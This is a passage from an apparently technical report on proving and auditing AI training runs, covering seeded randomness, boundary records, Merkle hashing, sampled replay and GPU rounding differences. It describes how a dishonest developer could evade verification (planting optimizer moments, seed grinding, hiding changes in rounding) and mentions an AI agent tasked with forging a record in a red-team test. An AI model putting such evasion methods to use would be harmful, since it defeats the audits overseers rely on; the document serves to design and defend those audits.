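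Each training process usually has several random generators. *Save random generator states and resume training for DDP*, a post on the PyTorch forum, lists four states to save per process for an exact restart: PyTorch's on the CPU, PyTorch's on the GPU, NumPy's, and Python's. A run on 1,000 GPUs would have about 4,000 states to save.

A counter-based generator computes each number directly from a key k and a position n, as xₙ = b_k(n). Salmon, Moraes and colleagues introduced two that are now standard, Philox and Threefry, in *Parallel Random Numbers* (2011). The millionth number takes no longer to compute than the first, so a proof that starts in the middle of a run doesn't have to repeat the earlier draws.

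PyTorch uses Philox on Nvidia graphics processors, and JAX uses Threefry, but neither choice removes the state by itself. PyTorch stores a seed and an offset, which advances as the program draws numbers. A JAX program typically splits its key in two whenever it needs random numbers, uses one half and carries the other forward. Each training segment must then pass the current offset or key to the next. A seed and the step number are enough only if the program computes every position in the random sequence from the step number.

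### Deriving each random value from the seed and the step

Suppose the specification gives every use of randomness its own key, K = H(master seed ‖ label), and u(K, …) is a number between 0 and 1 computed from that key and a position. Four common uses then look like this:

- Dropout sets a random share of the network's internal values to zero during training, so that the network doesn't come to depend on any one of them. At a rate of 10%, the program drops value i in layer l at step t if u(K_drop, t, l, i) < 0.1.
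- Augmentation changes training images at random, for instance by cropping them. The crop for image j in epoch e comes from u(K_aug, e, j).
- Stochastic rounding turns 2.3 into 3 with probability 0.3 and into 2 otherwise, which keeps the average right. Value i at step t goes up if u(K_round, t, i) < 0.3.
- Privacy noise follows a bell curve. The Box–Muller formula makes one such value from two uniform numbers: z = √(−2 ln u₁) · cos(2πu₂).

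These positions refer to layers, images and values, not to machines. Salmon and colleagues point out that the random numbers therefore stay the same when the hardware arrangement changes. A checker with 8 graphics processors could reproduce the dropout masks of a run on 1,000.

Without separate labels, two random operations could use the same number. Suppose dropout and stochastic rounding share a random number u between 0 and 1, and dropout keeps a value only if u is at least 0.1. A surviving 2.3 then rounds up only if u is between 0.1 and 0.3, which happens 22% of the time instead of 30%, and a surviving 2.05 never rounds up. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues avoid this with a master seed, a registered list of random components and a label for each. They also require fixed-length encodings, since "layer 1, value 23" and "layer 12, value 3" could otherwise both become 123.

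The specification must also define which processes share random numbers. Processes need the same dropout mask if they hold copies of the same values, and different masks if they hold different slices. The Megatron training library keeps separately named generator states for three kinds of parallel work, according to NVIDIA's *core.tensor_parallel.random*.

Experienced developers get this wrong too. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) mentions a bug in a run that divided each layer between several processors. According to *Smol Training Playbook Reading Note* (2025), the program gave every processor the same seed. After 1 trillion tokens, the 3-billion-weight model was doing worse than expected. The developers then found the cause and had to restart the run. A proof of training wouldn't have caught the bug if they had generated the specification from the same faulty program.

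Salmon and Moraes warn in *Random123* that generators such as Philox and Threefry are unsuitable for cryptography or security. This doesn't matter for dropout with a public seed. But anyone who worked out the key behind privacy noise could subtract the noise, so the noise needs a cryptographic generator.

### Noise that the prover chooses

Differential privacy limits how much one person's data can affect the outcome of training. A training procedure A satisfies it if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's data and any set of outcomes S,

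Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

where smaller ε and δ mean stronger privacy. The usual method shortens each example's gradient to a maximum length C, averages the results to get ḡ, and adds Gaussian noise n with standard deviation σC. The new weights are W′ = W − η(ḡ + n).

*VeriDP* (Abdolmaleki, Asadi and colleagues, 2026) presents a protocol for proving such steps in zero knowledge. If the prover could choose the noise n, the proof would not establish privacy. Any vector, including zero, is a possible Gaussian draw, so checking the value alone cannot show that it was random. The prover could also reach any weights W′ in a single step by setting n = (W − W′)/η − ḡ, which is more control than it would get from choosing the optimizer's moments freely.

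The protocol therefore computes the noise inside the proof from a seed. The prover commits to a secret random value k, and the seed for step t is

s = k ⊕ H(Com(k) ‖ run identifier ‖ t ‖ batch number ‖ dataset commitment)

where Com(k) is the commitment and ⊕ compares two bit strings, giving 1 wherever they differ. The prover can't work backwards from a desired seed, because changing k also changes Com(k) and therefore the hash.

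The formal definition in the same paper gives a different formula, a hash of the run identifier, step, batch number and dataset commitment. None of these inputs is secret, so anyone could compute the noise. The protocol also lists the weights before each step as public, so an observer could subtract the noise and recover the average gradient the noise was supposed to hide. Implementers should use the version with k.

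The value of k must also stay the same throughout the run. Com(k) is an input to every step's proof, but the formula for the recursive proof passes on only the dataset commitment, the commitment to the initial weights, the current weights and the previous proof. Unless an implementer adds Com(k) to that list, the prover may be able to choose a new k at every step.

Seed grinding is still possible with a single k. A prover can try several seeds without proving anything and then prove only the run it prefers, although Abdolmaleki and colleagues argue that exploring each seed would take a full proof. For one step's noise on a million weights, choosing the best of 1,000 seeds would reduce the overall size of the noise by only about 0.2%, but it could push the weights about three standard deviations in a direction the prover likes.

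For real deployments, they also suggest publishing the commitment before training, adding a public beacon value to the hash, and allowing only one proof per run identifier. As with shuffling seeds, the beacon value should appear only after the commitment.

### An inventory of smaller stored values

The items below are common in real training programs. Which of them a boundary needs depends on the program.

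| Stored item | What it does | Example | Effect of dropping it at a boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-precision master weights | Accumulate updates too small for 16-bit weights to register | Megatron | Weights jump to the nearest 16-bit value |
| Loss scale and its counter | Enlarge the loss so that small 16-bit gradients don't become zero | PyTorch's gradient scaler | The program may skip different updates |
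| FP8 scaling history | Recent largest values, used to fit numbers into 8 bits | NVIDIA's Transformer Engine | Numbers round differently or become zero |
| Batch-normalisation statistics | Running mean and variance, used by the finished model | ResNet image networks | Usually the same weights, but different outputs |
| Averaged weights | Smooth out the last stretch of training | Stable Diffusion | A different released model |
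| Expert-routing biases | Steer tokens away from overloaded parts of the network | DeepSeek-V3 | Tokens go to different parts |
| Compression error buffers | Hold whatever compressed gradient messages left out | PowerSGD | Part of the gradient is lost |
| Reference policy | Earlier model that the trained one must stay close to | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Training pulls towards a different model |
| Stored rollouts | Generated answers still waiting for a training step | PPO, a reinforcement-learning method | The next update uses different data |

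As with the moments, a deliberately chosen replacement can do much more harm than an accidental loss.

**Master weights.** In BF16, the usual 16-bit format, neighbouring values near 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart. With a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, rounding erases a typical update from the BF16 weights, and only the master copy keeps it. If the commitment at a segment boundary covers only the BF16 weights, the prover can place each master weight anywhere in its rounding interval, a range of about 12 learning rates. A prover who always picks the upper end can raise the weight by another interval whenever the next segment moves it slightly upwards.

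**Loss scale.** By default, PyTorch's scaler starts at 65,536 and doubles after 2,000 steps without an overflow. When a gradient overflows, the scaler halves the scale and skips the update. Suppose 2¹⁶ is the largest scale that works and the prover falsely sets the scale to 2¹⁰⁰. The program then skips the next 84 updates, and the model learns nothing from those batches. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues treat loss scaling as a stateful rule with a declared update, which prevents this if the proof also carries the scale from one segment to the next.

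Stable Diffusion's training code keeps a running average of the weights with a decay of 0.9999 per step, so 90% of a planted average would remain after 1,000 correct steps. If the developer releases the averaged weights, the released model can come mostly from the planted average even when the ordinary weights and moments match at every boundary. Planted values fade much faster in batch-normalisation statistics. PyTorch's default keeps 90% of the old value at each step, so a planted value is almost gone within 100 steps, and only boundaries near the end of the run matter for these statistics.

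**Routing biases.** DeepSeek-V3 sends each token to a few of the 256 "experts" in a layer. It chooses them by adding each expert's stored bias to a score between 0 and 1. For most of training, the biases moved by 0.001 per step, so an expert whose bias starts 1 too low would need about 1,000 steps to recover and would learn very little for much of that time. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues leave such networks to a later extension, which would commit to the chosen experts and fix a rule for ties. They list balancing terms in the loss as part of that extension, but not stored biases.

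The next training step adds the error buffer to the gradient, so a prover can use the buffer to insert a false gradient. If the false values survive compression and are much larger than the real gradients, Adam with its usual settings moves each weight by a total of about 32 times the learning rate. Gradient clipping would reduce this movement.

In reinforcement learning, a model trains on its own answers, called rollouts, which a fixed rule or another model scores. If the reference policy never changes, the specification can name a commitment to it, as Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's developers replaced theirs with the latest model every 400 steps, which makes the reference policy part of the training state. If nothing constrains the rollouts, a prover could train on text that the model never produced. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would therefore commit to the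 seed and sampling settings of every rollout, so that the proof can check the stored text. A scoring model's training needs a commitment too, so they recommend starting with maths and code, where a rule can score the answers.

### Testing that nothing is missing

Lists like this one are never complete, and developers leave things out by accident. The Kempner Institute's default script, for example, repeats data after a restart. Older versions of PyTorch could copy the same NumPy generator state into every data-loading process, so they all applied the same "random" augmentations. Written protocols can omit state too. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe the next weights as a function of the current weights and the gradient, which leaves out Adam's moments, although their formal definition does include optimizer state in each step's commitment.

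One way to find omitted state is to export the training step as a function that reads only its declared inputs and changes only its declared outputs. Liu and Sharma do this with the export tools in JAX and PyTorch, then use the exported program for replay. They also limit the program's size, because a program with the training data built in wouldn't need any batches. Random seeds have to enter as part of the state or the batch. A seed that the trainer supplies with the batch still needs a rule for how it is chosen, since replay shows only that the step used it.

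In this design, export turns any undeclared input into a constant. A forgotten learning rate would keep its value from export, so replay would fail once the schedule changed the rate. This failure is annoying for an honest developer but much better than a silent omission. The method can't reveal an omitted value that stays constant during the test, and it doesn't cover code outside the step, such as the data loader or a separate update of the averaged weights.

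Random draws are awkward to export. PyTorch's *decompositions_for_rng.py* rewrites them as functions of an explicit seed and offset on Nvidia GPUs, but stops with an error on CPUs, where PyTorch has no counter-based generator. According to a comment in the code, operations such as dropout can hide a random draw.

Resuming from the boundary record alone tests the whole program:

1. Run the training twice without interruption and check that the complete states match bit for bit. If they don't, the program isn't deterministic and the remaining steps can't isolate an omission.
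2. Run it again, stop at a boundary and write the record.
3. On a clean machine, load only the record, the specification and the dataset, and continue.
4. Compare every stored value with the uninterrupted run.

Comparing only the weights would miss the averaged weights and batch-normalisation statistics. Continuing for only a few steps could miss the loss-scale counter, which may take 2,000 steps to affect training. It also helps to stop the run at awkward moments, such as mid-epoch or between generating rollouts and training on them.

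The developer should then change the items in the record one at a time. If the continuation stays the same, either the program doesn't need that item or it gets the value from somewhere else. The proofs need a similar test, which checks that the verifier rejects two neighbouring segments that disagree about one item.

A resume test catches accidental mistakes well, but a dishonest developer could run it on a different program. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues have the proof checker reject any operation outside the specification's vocabulary. Their list of layer operations includes two kinds of normalisation but not batch normalisation, so the checker would reject a network that uses it until someone added the operation and, ideally, its running statistics. They also want the tool that converts training code into a specification to stop at an unsupported operation instead of silently dropping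 it.

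## What a boundary record contains and how two segments are joined

A single boundary record can cover everything a prover could change between segments, from the optimizer's moments to the loss scale. The record is a list of numbers and hashes totaling less than 300 bytes, however large the model is. Two segments join if the record at the end of one is identical to the record at the start of the next.

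### The fields of the record

Suppose a developer proves a run in segments of 1,000 steps. The record at step 2,000 could look like this:

| Field | Contents | What a prover could do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Run identifier | Hash of the starting commitments and a one-time number from the verifier | Present a different attempt as the registered run |
| Segment number | 2 | Leave out or reorder segments |
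| Global step | 2,000 | Move to another point in the learning-rate schedule |
| Specification hash | Hash of the specification and the amendments in force | Prove each segment under different rules |
| Weights root | Merkle root of the full-precision weights | Continue from a different model |
| Optimizer root | Merkle root of the moments and Adam's own step count | Plant moments that push or freeze weights |
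| Data cursor | Epoch, number of items used, and hashes of any partly used buffers | Repeat or skip data |
| Random key | Commitment to the master seed, plus the offsets of any stateful generators | Pick new dropout masks or privacy noise |
| Secondary state root | Merkle root of the loss scale, averaged weights, routing biases and so on | Make the program skip updates, or replace the released average |
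| Previous record's hash | Hash of the record at step 1,000 | Rewrite earlier records after learning which steps the verifier will check |

If the verifier has a full proof of every segment, some of these fields are partly redundant. To be inserted, a segment from another run would have to start from exactly the same weights, moments and data position, so inserting it would achieve little. The run identifier is mainly useful for a register of attempts, and the segment number only helps reveal a missing record.

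The previous record's hash matters most when the verifier checks only a sample of steps. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues build a chain of this kind with one link per step:

anchorₜ = H("ANCHOR/LINK" ‖ anchorₜ₋₁ ‖ Com(wₜ) ‖ hₜ ‖ t)

Com(wₜ) is the commitment after step t, and hₜ is a fingerprint of the network traffic during the step. The verifier signs the last anchor before revealing which steps to open, so the developer can't adjust the chain to suit the sample. Liu and Sharma also sign each record with a new key, made by hashing the previous one, so someone who steals the current key can't recover earlier keys and re-sign earlier records.

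To hide a guessable field, such as the data cursor or the root of a public base model, a developer must use a commitment with added randomness. Two such commitments to the same state differ unless they use the same randomness, so the proofs on both sides of a boundary should open the same commitment.

### Hashing that doesn't depend on the machines

The roots are useful only if everyone with the same state computes the same root. This takes some care in a large run, because the training program splits most tensors (arrays of numbers, such as a weight matrix) across processors.

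A program can split a 4 by 4 matrix between two processors by rows or by columns. If the matrix contains the numbers 1 to 16, row by row, the first processor holds 1 to 8 under the row split and 1, 2, 5, 6, 9, 10, 13 and 14 under the column split. Hashing each processor's memory and combining the results would therefore give two different roots for the same matrix. A developer who moved a run from 1,000 processors to 500 could then fail the joining check without changing any weights.

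The specification should therefore define the hash on whole tensors:

1. List the tensors by name in a fixed order, with their shapes and number formats.
2. Put each tensor's values in a fixed order, such as row by row, and leave out any padding.
3. Cut the values into chunks at fixed positions and hash each chunk.
4. Combine the chunk hashes into one root per tensor, and the tensor roots into one root for the whole state.

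AFTUNE, the system described in *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), uses a similar method for single tensors. It flattens each tensor and cuts it into chunks, which the GPU hashes in parallel. The CPU then hashes the joined chunk hashes. Chunks range from 1,024 values for a small image model to 4,096 for a language model with 14 billion weights. Changing the chunk size changes the final hash, so the specification has to state the size.

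Row-by-row chunks are awkward when the program splits a matrix by columns, because each chunk is then spread across several processors. Square tiles mostly avoid this. If the specification divides a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix into tiles of 128 by 128, the program can split it 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 ways in either direction without cutting through a tile. Each processor hashes its own tiles and needs to send only the hashes to the others.

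A few details commonly go wrong:

- Some programs pad the vocabulary to a size that depends on the number of processors. The padding should stay out of the hash.
- Programs that divide the optimizer state between processors may join many tensors into one long buffer and cut it into equal parts. One processor can then hold the end of one tensor's moments and the start of another's, so the program needs a map back to tensor names.
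- Processors may hold several copies of the same tensor. The root should include it once, after the program has checked that the copies agree.
- Random generators and data loaders often have separate state in each process, and this state has no layout-free form. This is another reason to derive random values from the seed and step and to record one global data position.

A simple test is to save the state from an eight-way split, load it into a four-way split, and compare the roots before training resumes.

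### The joining check

The verifier starts with the first record and works through the segments in order. Each segment comes with a start record, an end record, a step count and a proof.

```
check_run(first, segments, released_weights_root):
    require allowed_start(first)
    current = first
    for s in segments:
        require s.start == current              # the join: every field
        require s.end.run == current.run
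        require s.end.number == current.number + 1
        require s.end.step == current.step + s.steps
        require allowed_spec(current.spec, s.end.spec)
        require s.end.previous == hash(current)
        require verify(s.proof, s.start, s.end)
        current = s.end
    require current.weights == released_weights_root
    accept
```

The function `allowed_spec` accepts the same specification hash, or a new one if a published amendment takes effect at that boundary. The function `verify` checks the segment's proof, which has to cover the data cursor and the random generators as well as the weights and moments.

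The toy optimizer from earlier, with one weight and one running average, shows how the check works. Each segment is one step long, with a batch of three items. The table shows actual values where a real record would contain hashes.

| Field | End of segment 1 | Start of segment 2, honest | Start of segment 2, spliced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run identifier | A | A | A |
| Segment number | 1 | 1 | 1 |
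| Global step | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Weight | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Running average | 2 | 2 | −8 |
| Data cursor | Epoch 1, 3 items used | Epoch 1, 3 items used | Epoch 1, 3 items used |

The honest segment passes and ends with a weight of 0.5. The spliced segment fails at `s.start == current` because the optimizer roots differ. The mismatch doesn't reveal that the planted value was −8, only that it wasn't the value from segment 1.

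The prover could try to avoid the mismatch by writing −8 into the end record of segment 1 as well. The records would then agree, but `verify` would reject segment 1, because the update rule gives an average of 2. If the records had no field for the average, both segments would pass, as in the earlier example.

In a recursive proof, the same loop runs inside the proof, and the verifier sees only the first and last records. The loop still has to compare every field, including the moment commitments. In Akgül and colleagues' scheme, the trainer makes these commitments, but the aggregation algorithm doesn't include them.

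### Continuations and new stages

The check above is for a continuation, where the whole training state carries over. Developers also start new stages, in which they keep the weights but deliberately replace most of the other state. The usual example is fine-tuning a model whose developer released only the weights. Without the optimizer's moments, nobody outside the original company could continue the run exactly.

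| Field | Continuation | New stage |
|---|---|---|
| Run identifier | Same | New |
| Global step | Carries on | 0 |
| Weights | Same | Match the base model's published hash |
| Moments and Adam's step count | Same | Zero |
| Learning rate | Next point on the schedule | Start of a new schedule |
| Data cursor | Next item in the order | Start of a newly committed dataset |
| Random key | Same | New, under the agreed seed rule |
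| Previous record's hash | The preceding record | The base run's last record, if there is one |

In the pseudocode, a new stage is a new run, and `allowed_start` applies the right-hand column. Anyone who knows the tensors' shapes can check that the moments are zero by computing the Merkle root of all-zero moments and comparing it with the record. If the architecture is secret or the commitments contain added randomness, the developer has to prove that the moments are zero instead.

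The specification or a dated amendment has to declare each new stage. Otherwise the prover could label any boundary a new stage, then reset the optimizer's moments and start a new learning-rate schedule whenever that seemed useful. The developer's public claim should also match the declared stages. "We fine-tuned this model from these weights" is a weaker claim than "this is one continuous run", because it leaves out where the weights came from.

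Proposals differ in how they deal with that missing history. Jin and colleagues require the provider to publish a hash of the base model before any fine-tuning contract exists, so that the provider can't prepare a tampered base model for a particular client. A base model that was bad from the beginning would still pass. Liu and Sharma give the verifier the entire starting state and assume that the trainer can hide little in it from inspection. That seems reasonable for optimizer moments that should be zero, but optimistic for billions of weights. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want the chain to reach back to pre-training.

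Released files can also break the link to the base run. If the run's last record covers 32-bit master weights and the developer releases 16-bit or averaged weights, the hashes won't match. The last record should therefore include a hash of the released file, with a proof that the file follows from the final state by rounding or averaging.

LoRA fine-tuning needs less new state because the frozen weights have the same root in every record and only the added matrices have optimizer moments. AFTUNE stores the frozen weights once and saves only the added matrices at later boundaries.

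### What published designs carry across a boundary

Five published designs differ in the state they carry and in how they join neighbouring training segments. One of them, *OVIG* (2026), hasn't come up yet. In it, a provider trains a model for others and a committee replays sampled intervals of the run.

| Design | State carried across | How neighbouring pieces join | What the verifier checks |
|---|---|---|---|
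| Liu and Sharma | Weights, optimizer state, schedule data | Every step has "before" and "after" fingerprints, and the verifier compares all neighbouring pairs | A random sample of steps, 1% in the experiments |
| Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues | Weights in the main text, weights and optimizer state in the formal definition | One commitment per step, in a hash chain | Sampled values in sampled steps |
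| *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* | Weights | Each proof builds on the previous one | Every step |
| Jin and colleagues | Weights and optimizer state of each layer | Neighbouring blocks share one hash | Sampled blocks |
| *OVIG* | Weights and optimizer state | Neighbouring intervals share an endpoint | Sampled intervals |

Liu and Sharma's double record of each boundary also catches honest mistakes, such as reloading the wrong file. The other designs use one commitment for both sides, so the two sides can't differ. *OVIG* puts all the endpoints into one Merkle tree, and each leaf includes its interval and step numbers, so the provider can't rearrange the endpoints. The provider publishes the root only after training, so the root fixes the endpoints before the committee samples them but doesn't show when the provider produced them.

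AFTUNE also divides the model by layers, because the protected memory on Jin and colleagues' machines is only 16 gigabytes. A typical block covers four layers for eight steps. The provider hashes the weights and optimizer state at the block's first and last steps. At every step, it also hashes the values that enter and leave the four layers in both directions. A checker can then replay the block on its own. The block's inputs are correct if the layers below were computed correctly, its incoming gradients are correct if the layers above were, and its starting weights and optimizer state are correct if the preceding block was. This chain of trust ends at the client's data and the published hash of the base model.

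Each design leaves some state for the implementer to deal with:

- Jin and colleagues take the hash of the initial weights as trusted but give no such anchor for the initial optimizer state. The specification has to require zero moments at the first step. Their list of recorded hashes also has no entry for random generators.
- Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' main text leaves out Adam's moments, as mentioned earlier, and their worked example uses plain gradient descent. Their formal definition puts optimizer state into Com(wₜ), yet it still writes the training step as a function of the batch and wₜ₋₁, where w elsewhere means the weights. An implementer should read w as the whole training state.
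- Kaizen, the system in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, needs no separate joining check when the developer stops and continues later, because each proof covers all the training so far. But recursion joins only what the commitment contains, so a version for Adam would still need the additions described earlier.
- Liu and Sharma hash every batch but treat it as an input to the step, so replay succeeds with any batch the trainer used. A verifier who cares about order has to compare the recorded hashes with the declared order.

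### What Liu and Sharma prove and what they measure

Liu and Sharma give the most detailed guarantee for a sampled audit. If at least k recorded steps are false, the probability that the verifier accepts the run is at most

max(1 − p·g/|Θ|, 1 − p)^k

where p is the share of steps that the verifier replays, |Θ| is the number of weights, and g comes from the way they fingerprint weights.

To save time, the scheme hashes a sketch of the weights at each step instead of all the weights. It makes the sketch by multiplying each weight matrix by a much narrower random matrix. Some changes to the weights leave the sketch the same, but any such change has to alter at least g weights. When the verifier selects a step for replay, the program compares the sketch, the complete optimizer state and one randomly chosen weight.

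The guarantee is useful against false optimizer state because the replay compares the whole state. Each false step therefore has a 1 − p chance of escaping detection, as in the earlier sampling formula.

For false weights with correct optimizer state, the proved bound is very weak. The prover can see the sketch and could choose a change that doesn't affect it, so only the comparison of one weight could detect the change. If the model has 2 billion weights, p is 1% and g is 22, then p·g/|Θ| is about 10⁻¹⁰, and even for 100,000 false steps the theorem only limits the prover's chance of success to 99.999%. This is a worst case, and a hidden change that affected every weight would give each false step a 1% chance of detection, as with the moments. The chance would be one in 10,000 if the change affected 1% of the weights.

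The experiments are much more encouraging than the bound. Liu and Sharma added, removed and swapped training sequences in amounts that earlier research found were enough to poison a model. Replaying 1% of the steps caught these attacks almost every time. These attacks affect many steps, though, so the result doesn't apply to a single swap. Random changes to the weights of a 100-million-weight model were also almost always detectable.

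They also attacked the sketch directly by optimizing the weights to behave differently on chosen text, allowing only changes that would leave the sketch the same in exact arithmetic. The sketch still detected every result they plotted, presumably because of rounding errors, which a more careful attacker might be able to avoid. In a separate test, an AI agent spent eight hours trying to forge a record and failed. None of the experiments swapped optimizer state.

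Two parts of this design need to change if a segment ends with the state on disk. The theorem assumes that the attested program ensures the weights stay in the same memory from one step to the next, because matching sketches alone wouldn't rule out a hidden change, but a restart clears that memory. Liu and Sharma's format also makes a full hash of the weights optional when the trainer saves a checkpoint, and it should be required at a segment boundary.

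The other part is the optimizer fingerprint, which the program computes using secret random multipliers. Within a run, the chance that two different optimizer states get the same fingerprint is at most about 2⁻ᵀ, where T is the number of hashing rounds, so 40 rounds bring it to about one in a trillion. But because the program then discards the multipliers, nobody can recompute the fingerprint later from a stored file of moments, so a boundary record also needs an ordinary hash of the moments.

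### One swap in a sampled audit

A verifier should compare the two 32-byte hashes at every boundary, because the comparison takes almost no computation. Replaying steps takes a lot, so it makes sense to replay only a sample. But if a run has 100,000 recorded steps and the verifier replays 1% of them, replay alone will probably miss a prover who swaps the optimizer moments once.

| What the verifier compares | What the prover does | Chance of detection |
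|---|---|---|
| No boundaries | Starts the next step from planted moments | 0% |
| Only the boundaries of replayed steps | Starts the next step from planted moments | 2% |
| Every boundary | Starts the next step from planted moments | 100% |
| Every boundary | Also records the planted moments as the previous step's result | 1% |

In the top row, every step is correct given its starting state, so even replaying all 100,000 steps would reveal no error. In the second row, the verifier detects the mismatch only if the sample includes one of the two steps beside it.

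The bottom row shows that comparing every boundary isn't sufficient in a sampled audit. The comparison forces the prover to put the lie inside a step, where a replay can find it, but the verifier has only a 1% chance of replaying that step. The same is always true of designs with one commitment per boundary. Full proofs of every segment solve the problem, because the false step has no valid proof.

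Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues acknowledge this limit. If 1% of the steps are false, a sample of 1,000 steps misses all of them with probability 4.3 × 10⁻⁵. But if only one step in a run of a million is false, the same sample has a 0.1% chance of finding it. Jin and colleagues similarly report that, in an 8-billion-weight model, a change to 10% of the weights at one step can fit inside a single block, so a client who replays half of all blocks has a 50% chance of catching it. If the client misses it, later blocks start from the altered weights and pass their own checks.

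Sampling is enough to catch ordinary cheating, such as skipping a tenth of the training, but it can miss a swap of the optimizer state, where one false step can redirect the whole model.

A verifier could reduce that damage by checking the optimizer's arithmetic at every step and sampling only the gradient computation, which is far more work. No published design seems to do this, but the necessary components exist. For a few thousand randomly chosen weights, the developer would open the weight and its moments before and after the step, along with the committed gradient, and prove that the AdamW equations hold. Based on Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' estimates for each operation, a proof covering 4,605 weights per step would need roughly 50 million constraints (small equations that the proof system checks), compared with their estimate of 26 trillion for a sampled proof of a complete training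 step.

The prover could then no longer insert arbitrary moments across the model. They could still insert a false gradient at a step that the verifier doesn't replay, but with Adam's usual settings one false gradient moves a weight by at most about 32 times the learning rate. The substitution described earlier moved a weight by 1,000 times the learning rate. Changes to a very small share of the weights would probably still go undetected, and the developer would have to commit to the moments at every step instead of only at segment boundaries.

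## Rounding and hardware differences between a run and its replay

A replay is useful only if an honest rerun reproduces the recorded result, and by default it often doesn't. Computers round after almost every arithmetic operation, and different machines round at different points. A one-bit difference changes the hash of the whole state, so an honest developer could fail an audit because of rounding alone. But if the checker allows small differences, a dishonest developer can hide changes among them.

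### Why the order of addition matters

FP16, a 16-bit number format, can represent 65,504, but near that size it holds only every 32nd whole number. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, add 65,504, −65,504 and 1 in two orders:

- (65,504 − 65,504) + 1 = 0 + 1 = 1
- 65,504 + (−65,504 + 1) = 65,504 − 65,504 = 0, because −65,503 rounds to −65,504

Both calculations follow the rounding rules. Each entry of a matrix product in a large network is a sum of thousands of terms, and several things determine the order in which a machine adds them:

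- **The kernel**, which is the GPU program for one operation. It divides a long sum between threads and then combines their partial sums. Some kernels combine them in whatever order the threads finish, so even the same machine can give different results twice. Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core*, find that order has the largest effect on the final bits, and that two kernels can each be perfectly repeatable and still disagree.
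- **The GPU model.** Badash and colleagues report a sum of four products that comes to 0 on an Nvidia L40S and 0.0020 on an A100. Nvidia's documentation, which *An SMT Formalization of Mixed-Precision Matrix Multiplication* (2025) quotes, leaves the order and rounding unspecified. According to *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (2025), GPU generations differ even within a single matrix instruction.
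- **The number of GPUs.** If eight GPUs share a matrix product, the program adds eight partial sums, and if four share it, the program adds four longer ones. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) removes this difference by fixing one tree of additions within and between GPUs. Training runs face the same problem when they resume on fewer machines after a failure.

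These differences start in the last few bits, but they can grow because each training step builds on the previous one. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) trained the same models on three types of GPU with the same software, seed and deterministic settings. The weights drifted further apart as training went on.

### Repeating the arithmetic exactly

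The most direct solution is for the training specification to fix the kernels, the order of every sum and the number of GPUs. A checker with the same hardware then gets the same bits and only has to compare hashes.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured how much deterministic mode slows training for a Llama model with 7 billion weights on eight H100 GPUs. Steps took 1.6% longer with sequences of 2,048 tokens, 3.9% longer with 4,096 and 8.2% longer with 8,192. Most of the slowdown comes from the backward pass of attention, the part of the network that relates tokens to each other. That pass takes 23–82% longer.

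Their test divided the stored weights between GPUs but not the calculations within a layer. Many large runs also use tensor parallelism, which splits each layer's calculations between GPUs, so the GPUs have to add up partial results at every layer. For messages above 128 megabytes, the two settings that kept these sums deterministic reduced communication bandwidth by 64% and 89%. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think the faster setting could add 6–10% to the time per step, or much less if the GPUs communicate while they compute. They haven't measured the slowdown in a full run, and they propose writing a special routine for these sums.

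Newer kernels are reducing the slowdown. *DASH* (2026) reports that one widely used deterministic attention kernel loses up to 37.9% of throughput, and presents a schedule that makes the deterministic backward pass up to 1.28 times as fast. Earlier work had found that a fixed order reduces matrix-multiplication speed by about 20%. Yang and colleagues built a fixed order into a GPU compiler, and 19 of their 27 test kernels ran within 10% of the unconstrained versions' speed. They also describe the training software of DeepSeek-V4, a large language model, as deterministic from end to end. Its developers replaced Nvidia's matrix library with their own, which suggests that exact execution is practical for large runs if developers are willing to do that much engineering.

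Getting identical bits from different types of GPU takes longer. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) presents a library that performs operations in the same order on all hardware. The library adds less than 30% to the time for large matrix products, but about 60% to the time for training a Llama model with 1 billion weights on an A100. In the paper's protocol, two trainers who disagree compare hashes of the weights and optimizer state to find the first step where they differ, and then find the first operation that differs within that step. A referee recomputes only that operation. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) also reports identical bits on three GPU generations, but only for one kind of layer when running a finished model.

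A checker can also imitate the original GPU in software. Badash and colleagues worked out how three generations of Nvidia GPUs round and add, then reproduced 4,096 by 4,096 matrix products bit for bit on an ordinary processor. The developer doesn't have to change anything, and the checker only needs to know which GPU was used. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) extends the idea to a complete forward pass of a 4-billion-weight model, though not to training. Ordinary processors are far slower than GPUs at these calculations, so emulation suits a few disputed operations better than whole segments. Emulation also can't recover an order of operations that depended on which thread finished first.

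Under exact checking, a hardware fault looks like fraud. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a training run for a 405-billion-weight model would have roughly 100 to 1,000 silent errors, in which a chip returns a wrong value without warning. They list distinguishing these errors from deliberate changes as an open problem.

### Recording the rounding decisions

Srivastava and colleagues let the two machines' results differ within a layer, then use rounding to make them match again after each one. The trainer computes in 64-bit precision and rounds the layer's results to 32 bits, which removes most differences because they are in the last few bits.

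Rounding fails to remove a difference when a value lies almost halfway between two representable numbers. Suppose values are rounded to whole numbers. If the trainer's GPU computes 2.4999 and the auditor's computes 2.5001, the results round to 2 and 3. To prevent this mismatch, the trainer logs that it rounded down, and the auditor follows the log and also gets 2.

The trainer logs a rounding direction only for values near the halfway point and writes "ignore" for the rest, because following a logged direction elsewhere could create a mismatch. For example, if the trainer has 3.0001 and the auditor has 2.9999, both round to 3, but an entry of "down" would make the auditor round to 2.

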